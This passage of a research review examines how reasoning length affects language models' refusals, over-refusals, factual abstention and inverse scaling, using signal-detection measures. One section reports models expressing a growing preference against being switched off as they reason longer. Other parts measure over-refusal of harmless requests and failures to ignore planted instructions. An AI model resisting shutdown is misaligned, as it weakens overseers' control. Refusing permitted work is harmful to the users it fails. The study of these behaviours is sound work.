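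This is consistent with the first-token probe result, because the probe compares different requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compare different runs on the same request. The hidden state at the first token is nearly identical on all those runs, so it cannot be used to predict which of them will end in a refusal. The averages in the first column are also far below 0.5, the score for a prompt that a model refused half the time and fully complied with otherwise, so most requests get much the same treatment on every run. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that even this does not prove an early decision, because a model could decide afresh on each run and always reach the same decision.

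To find where runs diverge, they chose 32 prompts per model on which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after every sentence and, from each cut, had the model finish its reasoning and answer ten times. This estimates the forecast of the natural final answer and, unlike the continuation variance, lets later reasoning change the outcome. In the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, disagreement between the ten runs dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually.

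Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request about how to commit a crime, the model refused in all 15 runs when the opening described someone as asking the question. When the model took up the question as its own in the opening, it complied almost fully, with an average score of 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, which had the same teacher. Other openings led to mixed outcomes. The researchers had picked prompts on which the trace mattered, so these results do not show how common the effect is.

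The steps of a trace are clearly not independent here, because the first sentence influences everything that follows. This fits self-reinforcement, but it would also fit a starting point that varies widely from run to run, if the choice of opening moved the evidence most of the way to a bound. Either way, the request is the same in every run, so the random draw that produced the opening decides between refusal and compliance, and the early settling is not quick recognition of an obvious case. The gradual decline in GPT-OSS-20B looks more like ordinary accumulation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its function, but they cannot attribute the difference to imitation alone because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training.

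### A drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a change at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat replies, then applied it to every token of the prompts and reasoning traces. In models that often fulfil harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the trace, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the *refusal cliff*. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that most of the models they tested refused more often with shorter reasoning.

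Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. But in the probe's training data, all the refusals came from harmful requests and all the ordinary replies from a general chat collection, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. The long plateau would then mean only that the model recognizes the harm, as Gemma did with the six requests it fulfilled, and the drop would mark the point where the hidden state begins to reflect the coming reply.

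Switching off a small set of components that lowered the score at the closing marker made the models refuse more, so what happens at those tokens affects the decision. Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual compliances were at each point of the trace. They were far apart at the first token, much closer through the middle, and far apart again at the end. The decision may be hard to read in the middle because the hidden state there mostly reflects what the model is writing about.

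None of the standard variants of the theory produces a sudden reversal at a fixed marker. Under a constant drift, the evidence changes gradually, and it stops changing once it reaches a bound. Explaining such a reversal would require either an extra push towards compliance when the reasoning ends or a different rule at that point for turning evidence into an answer.

### Whether all three findings can hold

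A probe could predict the outcome from the first token even if the model really does reverse its decision at the end of its reasoning. If a model tends to abandon its refusal of a certain kind of request whenever it finishes reasoning, its compliance is predictable from the start, although it would have refused if stopped halfway. The probe estimates the final outcome, while cutting the trace short reveals the answer the model would give at that point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) similarly argues that predicting whether the final answer will be correct, however accurately, cannot by itself determine whether the model should stop now.

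The three findings are compatible. Differences between requests predict most refusals, the opening sentence can decide whether a distilled model refuses a request that is finely balanced for it, and some poorly aligned models may switch away from refusing as they finish reasoning. But these models cannot all fix their decision irreversibly at the first token. The evidence for early commitment is strongest for requests that already get nearly unanimous responses and weakest for borderline requests, where deliberation would be most useful.

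All of these reasoning models are small or mid-sized, and larger ones might deliberate more. Ri and colleagues found the same pattern of separation in five further models, one with 32 billion parameters, but that finding concerns how readable the outcome is, not whether reasoning changes it. They also cite earlier work in which larger models could still be unreliable on safety, so size may not solve the problem, but that work does not show when larger models decide whether to refuse.

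Training could also explain why these models settle early. R1-ACT, one of the safety methods that Ri and colleagues tested, trains a model on short traces in which a request is declared harmful and further consideration unnecessary. The four original models did not go through this training, but their developers may have used similar examples. If so, the models would have learned to commit early but not to reconsider when forced to continue.

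Training can make the outcome harder to predict from the first token. Two methods that used traces from other sources lowered the first-token AUROC by about 0.11, while two that used the model's own traces left it largely unchanged. Even where the AUROC fell, the number of reversals in the reasoning that affected the answer stayed about the same, so the later reasoning did not become more influential.

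## More caution or better judgement

SafeRemind's reminders made four models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, which could reflect more caution, a change in judgement or both. It is also unclear which of these changes when a model reasons for longer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides separate measures of caution and judgement.

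### Discrimination and criterion

The theory assumes that every request produces some amount of apparent harm and that the model refuses when this amount exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests produce more of it on average, but the two sets overlap, so any threshold lets some harmful requests through or blocks some harmless ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard definitions. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two sets in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones,

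d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z reverses the function Φ: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a lower c means more caution. When c is zero, the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

In the invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the model with short traces refused 60 harmful and 10 harmless ones, so d′ was 1.53 and c was 0.51. If it refuses 80 harmful and 10 harmless requests with long traces, d′ rises to 2.12, and its judgement has improved. c also falls, to 0.22, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two sets, which moves as they separate. If the model instead refuses 80 harmful and 30 harmless requests, d′ drops slightly to 1.37 and c falls to −0.16, so the extra refusals come entirely from caution.

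The diffusion model predicts how both numbers change with time. If harmful requests have drift v, harmless ones have drift −v, and the experimenter imposes the time T, then

d′ = 2v√T / s

c = −x0 / (s√T)

Discrimination (d′) depends on drift and time, while the criterion (c) depends on the starting point, whose influence fades over time. In the earlier example with a lean of 2 towards refusal, refusals of harmful requests dipped at T = 20 before recovering. Discrimination still improves throughout, with d′ rising from 0.4 at T = 4 to 0.9, 2 and 4 at the later times, while c moves from −1 to −0.1. Refusals dip because the model loses caution faster than it gains judgement. Shifting every drift towards refusal by u adds −u√T/s to c, so longer reasoning can make the model more cautious.

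If the model chooses when to stop, the bounds matter too. Raising both from 5 to 10, with a drift of 0.1 and no lean, increases d′ from 1.2 to 2.4. A higher d′ may therefore mean only that the model gathered more evidence before stopping, not that the evidence was better. With the bounds at 10, a lean of 2 towards refusal lowers c from 0 to −0.28 and leaves d′ almost unchanged. Moving only the refusal bound closer, from 10 to 6, lowers c to −0.34 and cuts d′ to 1.9, because the model decides on less evidence.

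### What safety training changed

Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of harmful requests and 6.0% of harmless ones before safety training. The z values are −1.12 and −1.55, so d′ is 0.43 and c is 1.34. ThinkSafe, a method that trains a model on safe reasoning traces it wrote itself, raised the two rates to 69.1% and 44.6%. The z values become 0.50 and −0.14, so d′ is 0.63 and c is −0.18.

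Most of this change comes from greater caution. If d′ had stayed at 0.43 and only the threshold, c, had moved, a model that refused 44.6% of harmless requests would have refused 61.7% of harmful ones. Caution alone therefore accounts for about 49 of the 56 percentage points by which refusals of harmful requests rose. If instead d′ had risen and c had stayed at 1.34, the model would have refused only 15% of harmful requests.

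The same calculation works for SafeRemind and for the other five training methods that Ri and colleagues tried, all of which teach the model to reason about a request's risk.

| Method applied to Qwen3-8B | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| SafeRemind (no training) | 19.2% | 11.0% | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| RAPO | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
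| ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| SafeKey | 43.7% | 28.0% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| R1-ACT | 43.0% | 37.8% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| STAIR | 46.2% | 45.3% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Every method made the model more cautious, but only RAPO and ThinkSafe clearly improved its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful compliance rate alone doesn't measure that ability. STAIR cut the rate from 86.9% to 53.8%, but the model then refused harmful and harmless requests almost equally often.

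SafeRemind also lowered c in the other three models, but its effect on d′ varied. In Olmo, d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.58, so the reminders improved its judgement. In GPT-OSS-20B, d′ hardly changed. In Phi, it fell from 0.36 to −0.10, which means Phi refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

These figures assume that apparent harm is normally distributed, with the same spread among harmful and harmless requests. Two pairs of rates are too few to test that assumption. If apparent harm varied only 12% less among harmful requests than among harmless ones, moving the threshold alone would reproduce Qwen3-8B's rates both before and after ThinkSafe. The rise in d′ could then be an artefact, although the large increase in caution would remain.

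Both numbers also depend on the prompts, and Ri and colleagues used difficult ones. The untrained Qwen3-8B refused 88.1% of prompts on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and only 1.1% of XSTest's safe prompts. Those rates give the same model a d′ of 3.5, compared with 0.43 on the difficult prompts. Dong and colleagues warn that the criterion also depends on the benchmark, because its midpoint comes from each benchmark's mix of examples.

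Refusal rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem, because z is infinite there. A common correction, used in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A model that refuses all of 100 harmful requests then gets a rate of 99.5%, and one that refuses all of 1,000 gets 99.95%. The second model's d′ is about 0.7 higher only because its test was longer.

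### Caution is easy to move

A developer can change a model's caution without changing how long it reasons. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They tested 13 models with eight types of instruction, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Response bias (c) averaged 0.55 with instructions to answer and 0.30 with instructions to refuse, and it was lower with instructions to refuse in all 13 models.

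Discrimination (d′) changed less than the models' readiness to refuse, and less consistently. It was 2.46 with instructions to answer and 2.25 with instructions to rely on evidence, and most other differences in d′ between prompts were not statistically significant. More specific instructions made the models readier to refuse but did not reliably improve d′. The three most capable models were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, so their individual results are imprecise.

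Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activity shifted its criterion, making it more likely to say yes. They then trained models to imitate their own altered copies, which shifted the criterion permanently without a significant change in discrimination. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination but also shifted the criterion. In this task, at least, caution and judgement are separable in a language model, as the theory requires.

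### Switching reasoning on

When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on, three of their models tended to refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. A change in a model's threshold for refusing would produce either pattern, with the threshold rising in the three models and falling in GPT-OSS-20B.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that separate the two effects, though for models that label text instead of responding to it. In one task, a model decided whether a user's message or another model's reply was safe. In the other, it decided whether an answer was faithful to a document or contained hallucinations. Each model labelled the same items with and without reasoning first. H is the share of unsafe or unfaithful items that the model flagged, and F is the share of acceptable items that it flagged. The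 values of d′ and c come from the counts for two general-purpose models that the researchers had not trained for either task.

| Model and task | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 80.1% → 77.9% | 1.64 → 1.67 | 0.31 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety | 79.5% → 82.0% | 1.65 → 1.79 | −0.01 → 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, hallucination | 67.2% → 73.1% | 1.52 → 1.30 | 1.15 → 0.40 |
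| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 78.8% → 80.3% | 1.60 → 1.71 | 0.01 → 0.13 |

Reasoning changed the criterion more than discrimination in every row, but the criterion didn't always move in the same direction. Both models became less cautious about safety, whereas Llama flagged hallucinations much more readily. Llama's accuracy on hallucinations rose by six points even though its discrimination got worse. Without reasoning, it had flagged only 35% of the unfaithful answers, so flagging more raised its accuracy. Higher accuracy after reasoning therefore doesn't by itself show better judgement.

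A company that screens millions of messages needs a low rate of false alarms. Chegini and colleagues therefore used the probability that a model gave to the label "unsafe" as a score, and set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of safe text. For one Llama model they had trained for safety classification, reasoning raised ordinary accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. At the strict threshold, however, the model caught only 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without.

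Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ on both tasks but lowered the share it caught at the strict threshold, from 32.6% to 30.4% on safety and from 46.1% to 38.0% on hallucinations. A single d′ cannot describe this change. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a higher d′ would mean catching more at every false-alarm rate. But after reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1 for wrong labels as well as right ones, so a strict threshold could not separate them.

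The diffusion model with bounds has the same weakness. With a drift of 0.1 towards the right answer, s = 1 and no lean, a decider that must answer after 50 units of time is right 76% of the time. If it flags only the items with the strongest evidence, it can catch 18% of harmful items with 1% false alarms. A decider that waits for a bound at 10 is right 88% of the time, but every item it flags has the same evidence, 10, so it can't tell which flags are more doubtful. It can reduce its false alarms to 1% only by dropping flags at random, and it then catches 7% of harmful items.

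If scores without reasoning still contain some of that information, combining the two modes should help. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave with and without reasoning on the hallucination task. At the strict threshold, the model caught 39.2% of hallucinations with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with the averaged scores. The averaged scores were also slightly more accurate than those from either mode alone.

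Chegini and colleagues propose instead that reasoning inflates a model's confidence in its errors. They cut reasoning traces after every token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at each point. For a harmless request to script a video about making money with AI tools, it climbed from 9% to 99%. It also climbed on average over all the false alarms they examined. But they selected these cases because the model ended up flagging them, so the scores had to finish high. In the full counts for the untrained Llama on the safety task, by contrast, reasoning removed 705 false alarms and created 63. It also lost 998 correct detections and gained 45, as one would expect if the model had mainly become less willing to flag anything.

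### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

Comparing reasoning with no reasoning does not show whether the length of a trace matters. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, studied this in guard models, which screen the messages going into and out of another model. They had DeepSeek-R1 write explanations averaging 15 sentences for the correct labels, then shorten them to between 1 and 10 sentences. They trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each length and scored the copies by F1, which combines the share of harmful text that a model catches with the share of its flags that are right.

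On standard safety tests, the model that wrote one sentence scored 0.841, the same as the model that wrote full traces. A model trained without any reasoning scored 0.832. This small gap might reflect a difference in caution rather than judgement. If a model's ability to tell harmful from harmless items (d′) stays at 2 and there are equal numbers of each, moving its threshold for calling an item harmful (c) from 0 to −0.5 lowers F1 from 0.841 to 0.833.

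The length of the reasoning mattered more when the models had to apply unfamiliar policies, such as a ban on tax advice. On these policies, models scored 0.878 with full traces, 0.854 with one-sentence traces and 0.845 with no reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps when a model still has information to combine. A model may need only a sentence to judge a familiar kind of harm, but it has to compare an unfamiliar rule with the text.

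Because each length had its own training, these results do not show what would happen if someone cut or extended one model's traces. Training may matter more than length. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model to work with or without reasoning, and on the standard tests it scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without. Learning from explanations apparently helped even when the model did not write any. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that adding reflection to safety training reduced false refusals while maintaining safety, which would mean a higher d′. An analysis of five safe prompts suggested that the trained model relied less on alarming words such as "kill".

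Training can also shorten a model's reasoning by rewarding short traces. After three small models were trained on mathematics with a penalty for length, they gave more blunt refusals and fewer explained ones on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. The overall balance between refusing and complying barely changed, and the direction of the change varied by model. Because the experiment included no harmless requests for comparison, it cannot distinguish caution from judgement.

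Wu and colleagues varied reasoning length directly, giving open models thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Refusals of harmful requests stayed roughly level, at around 70% for Qwen3-8B, in line with the weak protection Zaremba and colleagues had found for such requests. Other kinds of robustness improved. As its budget grew, QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected confidential text in about 80% of cases, up from 60%.

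Like Zaremba and colleagues, Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how clear the rule is, since their prompts told the model explicitly which instructions to ignore. The guard models also gained most from long traces when they had a written rule to apply. In the diffusion model, a clear rule could increase the drift, so that each unit of time adds more useful evidence.

These robustness tests count only one type of error, however, so a model's judgement can change while its measured refusal rate stays level. Suppose a model keeps refusing 70% of harmful requests as its reasoning budget grows, while its over-refusal rate falls from 20% to 5%. Its d′ would rise from 1.37 to 2.17.

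### Answering where the model had abstained

On factual questions, the criterion is how sure a model must be before it answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models questions without letting them look anything up. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they did not know. They lengthened the reasoning by raising effort settings or token budgets, or by adding the word "Wait" to the reasoning.

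For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently produce more right answers, but it sometimes produced many more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points between its lowest and highest reasoning effort. It had abstained at lower effort on 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. The extra reasoning made the model answer more often without adding much to its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is expected, because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

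A bound on the evidence may explain the change in willingness. In a model with two possible answers, the model answers if its evidence reaches +10 or −10 before time runs out, and otherwise abstains. If it knows nothing, the drift is zero, but noise alone will eventually carry the evidence to one of the bounds, and half of the resulting answers will be wrong. With s = 1, the model abstains in 69% of runs after 50 units of time, 37% after 100 and 1% after 400.

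Grok-3 mini and a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave fewer wrong answers with longer reasoning, mainly because they abstained more. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong at higher effort, it abstained on 93% and answered 7% correctly. Longer reasoning seems to have made these models require more certainty before answering, or weakened the evidence for doubtful answers.

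Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b, which sometimes invented details to support a tentative answer, a pattern that resembles self-reinforcing accumulation. As further evidence, they report that the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens as at low effort. This does not suggest that the model committed sooner.

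## Inverse scaling and overthinking: what has been measured

When gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer about factual questions, it gave more wrong answers because it abstained less often. In other experiments, longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers to questions that the model could answer correctly with little or no reasoning. *Inverse scaling in reasoning length* means that a model's average performance over many questions gets worse as it reasons longer, whereas *overthinking* occurs in a single trace. *Wasteful overthinking* is reasoning that continues after the model could have given its answer and doesn't change that answer. In *harmful overthinking*, the model would have answered correctly if stopped earlier, but it keeps reasoning and gives a wrong answer.

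Harmful overthinking can occur without inverse scaling, as in the diffusion example where extra time spoiled 2% of decisions but corrected 6%.

Wasteful overthinking is the easiest of these to demonstrate. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on simple questions, such as school arithmetic and finding the date 1,000 days from now. Reasoning made the models five to twenty times slower, usually with little gain in accuracy. On the easiest arithmetic problems, it raised the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 97.4% to 100% but lengthened its answers from 47 words to 320 on average. On GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5%, but most of the extra words went on questions it could answer without reasoning. Accuracy rose on both sets, so neither result is an example of inverse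 scaling.

### Asking for more reasoning, or leaving the length free

The best-known experiments on inverse scaling are from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy, so their results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. They tested nine models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. All nine are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

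In the *controlled* setup, the system prompt gave the model a token budget, added "think", "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told it to use the whole budget. The researchers switched reasoning off for a budget of zero. The o-series models had only their built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger requests produced only modestly longer traces, so Gema and colleagues grouped the answers by requested budget and plotted accuracy against each group's average length. Grouping by request prevents the model's choice of length from determining which answers count as long, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because a request for 16,000 tokens also suggests that the question is difficult.

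In the *natural* setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The model answered each question five times. The researchers put the shortest answer to each question in one group, the second-shortest in another, and so on, then compared the groups. Every group contains the same questions, so the long group can't have more of the hard ones, but it can still have more of the runs that went wrong early.

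A third, *cautioned* setup stated a budget of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens but told the model that it didn't have to use all of it.

Gema and colleagues called a change in accuracy a trend if it exceeded 2% and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They called changes above 2% with overlapping intervals noisy, and smaller changes flat. This rule makes chance results less likely to count as trends, but a trend can still be small. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini shows inverse scaling on one natural task, although its accuracy never fell below 92%.

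### Counting fruit, predicting grades and solving puzzles

The simplest task is counting two objects in a prompt that contains distractions. In an example from Gema and colleagues, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model must say how many fruits there are. The answer to all 2,500 questions of this kind is 2. Another 2,500 questions use snippets of Python code as the distraction.

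In a second task, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress, sometimes after seeing examples of 8 or 16 other students and their grades. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true grades, and a change of more than 0.05 counts as a trend. The third task has 200 logic puzzles in which clues determine facts such as which position belongs to the designer.

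| Task | When asked to reason more | In the longer of five natural answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractions | Claude models got worse; o3 and o3-mini stayed nearly perfect | Claude models and all three open models got worse |
| Counting, with Python distractions | Claude models got worse; o-series models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; most others changed little |
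| Grades, without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; most others were flat or noisy |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved overall; most others were noisy | All nine models got worse |

On the counting questions with mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions in the natural setup, but did not fall like this when the researchers asked it for more reasoning. The distractions may therefore have both lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and caused its errors, without the extra length itself lowering accuracy.

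The puzzles show the same problem more clearly. Every model did worse in its longer natural answers, yet several did better when asked to reason for longer. Gema and colleagues conclude that models allocate their own reasoning badly on this task. In the longest answers, models second-guessed themselves and tested many hypotheses, while in the shortest they worked through the clues in order. But a model that makes an early mistake will meet contradictions, then write more and second-guess itself more. The natural result alone cannot distinguish this from longer reasoning causing the mistakes, but the controlled result favours the explanation that early mistakes lead to longer answers.

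The strongest evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy comes from the Claude models on the counting task. Their accuracy fell in all three setups, including the cautioned one. In that setup, reasoning was always on and the model was free to stop early, so neither switching reasoning on nor an instruction to use up the budget can explain the fall.

The Claude models failed by trying to fit the irrelevant numbers into a calculation, while the o-series models mostly ignored those numbers but seemed to be misled by familiar-looking problems. In one variant, the researchers told the model that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1. o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added *more* distractions, perhaps because the famous birthday paradox became harder to recognise, though this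 explanation is inferred from the scores.

On the grades task, the best predictor is hours of study, which has a correlation of 0.73 with the true grade. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it other students' grades largely prevented this shift, and examples removed the decline in every model except o3-mini. ("Why accuracy can fall as reasoning grows" takes up the possible mechanisms.)

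### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of human-written multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI, taken from a 2023 collection. The questions ask, for example, whether a model would seek power or accept a change to its objectives. In one of the 953 questions about survival, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model must say whether it is okay with that. The score is the share of answers that express no wish to keep running.

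For Claude Sonnet 4, this share fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning grew. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71%. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 usually wrote that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing. With 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them, in less practical and more emotional language.

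A fall of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to be sampling noise, but it comes from one of 135 combinations of model and task, and Gema and colleagues focused on it because its trend was clear. Most of the others were flat or noisy. OpenAI's o3-mini got worse on questions about preferring short-term rewards. Several models gave less desirable answers to questions about accepting changed objectives once reasoning was switched on, but this effect mostly levelled off as the reasoning grew longer. Gema and colleagues therefore describe inverse scaling on safety questions as specific to certain models and tasks.

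They add that Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real or simulated, which they distinguish from more worrying kinds of self-preservation. The answer format can also affect the score. With only two options, a model that writes more about its doubts can score as more attached to survival without writing that it would resist being switched off. In one trace, the model was unsure whether it had feelings about its termination and chose "not okay" as the option that best conveyed this uncertainty.

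A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only without reasoning would still have missed the change. For this reason, Gema and colleagues recommend testing models at many reasoning lengths, and one clear case is enough to support that advice.

### Distractions in experiments from 2026

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the natural design, sorting five answers per question by length. Without added distractions, accuracy fell as answers got longer on a test of social bias and on hard reasoning problems, but rose on questions that combine several facts and on simulated customer service. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. The distractions also made the traces longer, so the objection about DeepSeek-R1 applies here too.

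*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies whether models ignore instructions contained in a reference text, a distraction closer to a security problem. Switching reasoning on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring these instructions, but it helped larger models. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for QwQ-32B, but they told the model in the prompt which instructions to ignore, and they lengthened its reasoning instead of switching it on. The prompt's guidance about a distraction may therefore matter as much as the amount of reasoning.

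### Accuracy that rises and then falls

On ordinary mathematics, researchers have often reported that accuracy rises with answer length up to some point and then declines. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, had two models with 1.5 billion parameters answer each question ten times. When they ranked each question's answers by length, accuracy always peaked at one of the four shortest ranks, and the shortest answer was right on over 60% of questions. But generation stopped at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on the harder problem set averaged more than 6,000, so many of the long wrong answers were probably cut off before they were finished.

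In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead imposed the reasoning length through budget forcing. On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell 2.5 points from its peak, or about five questions.

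Zhou and colleagues also report that lost right answers outnumbered new ones from about 7,000 tokens onwards, but their counts conflict with their accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens on, they count 79 right answers lost and 24 gained, which would leave 55 fewer on a set of 60 problems. Accuracy was also still rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, when it should have been falling according to the counts. The accuracy curve is better evidence than the counts, and it shows a plateau with at most a small decline.

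Some accuracy curves decline because traces drop out of the average as they finish. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* separates this effect from changes in the answers of traces that are still running. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but the departure of mostly correct traces lowered the average by 24.4. Stopping this model sooner because of the falling curve would therefore have made its answers worse. In all six models, answers within continuing traces improved on average.

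### Right answers lost along the trace

To find harmful overthinking directly, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each reasoning trace into steps at its line breaks. After each step, they added a sentence saying that the answer had suddenly become clear and made the model reply. If any of these replies was right but the final answer was wrong, the trace counted as harmful overthinking. If the final answer was also right, the steps after the first right reply counted as "verbose", their term for wasteful overthinking.

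The researchers tested five models on six sets of questions about images. The harmful rate was 3.9% for one model on diagrams and 23.3% for another on visual mathematics. On text-only questions, Qwen3 lost a right answer on 22.1% of graduate-level science questions and 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems. For InternS1, another open model, the rates were 20.3% and 33.3%.

Caldarella and colleagues also report the accuracy a model would have if it stopped at its first correct answer, which they call *optimal length*. For Qwen3 on the science questions, this is 77.9%, compared with 55.8% for full traces. The 22.1-point difference is the same quantity as the harmful rate, not a separate finding. They acknowledge that nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

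The rule's criteria for overthinking can also be met when there is none, just as failed rescues can occur when further reasoning does no harm. The coin tester who stops at a lead of five is right 88% of the time, but the correct side was ahead at some point in 59% of the wrong runs. By the definition above, about 7% of all runs would therefore count as harmful overthinking, and stopping each run at its "optimal length" would raise accuracy to 95%. Yet a tester who always stopped at the first lead of one would be right only 60% of the time.

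Lucky guesses add to the problem. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten points in a trace would hit the right one at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main cause, because harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This is a fair argument against pure guessing, though the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. It doesn't apply to the coin objection, which involves no guessing.

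A practical stopping rule did not help in the paper's experiments. Stopping each trace once its answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rule stopped some traces that had only temporarily lost a right answer and would have recovered it.

A fairer test starts from a right answer and samples what happens next. *Conserved Verdicts* does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 379 checkpoints, each the first in its trace where the model had the right answer. This choice did not depend on how the trace later ended. The model continued from each checkpoint four times with fresh random draws. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the checkpoints, all four continuations kept the right answer.

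The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% at the other points. Harmful overthinking does occur in this model, but it is uncommon and tends to recur on the same problems. The rate could be quite different for larger models, or for judgements about requests rather than mathematics.

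### Why the best stopping point looks too good

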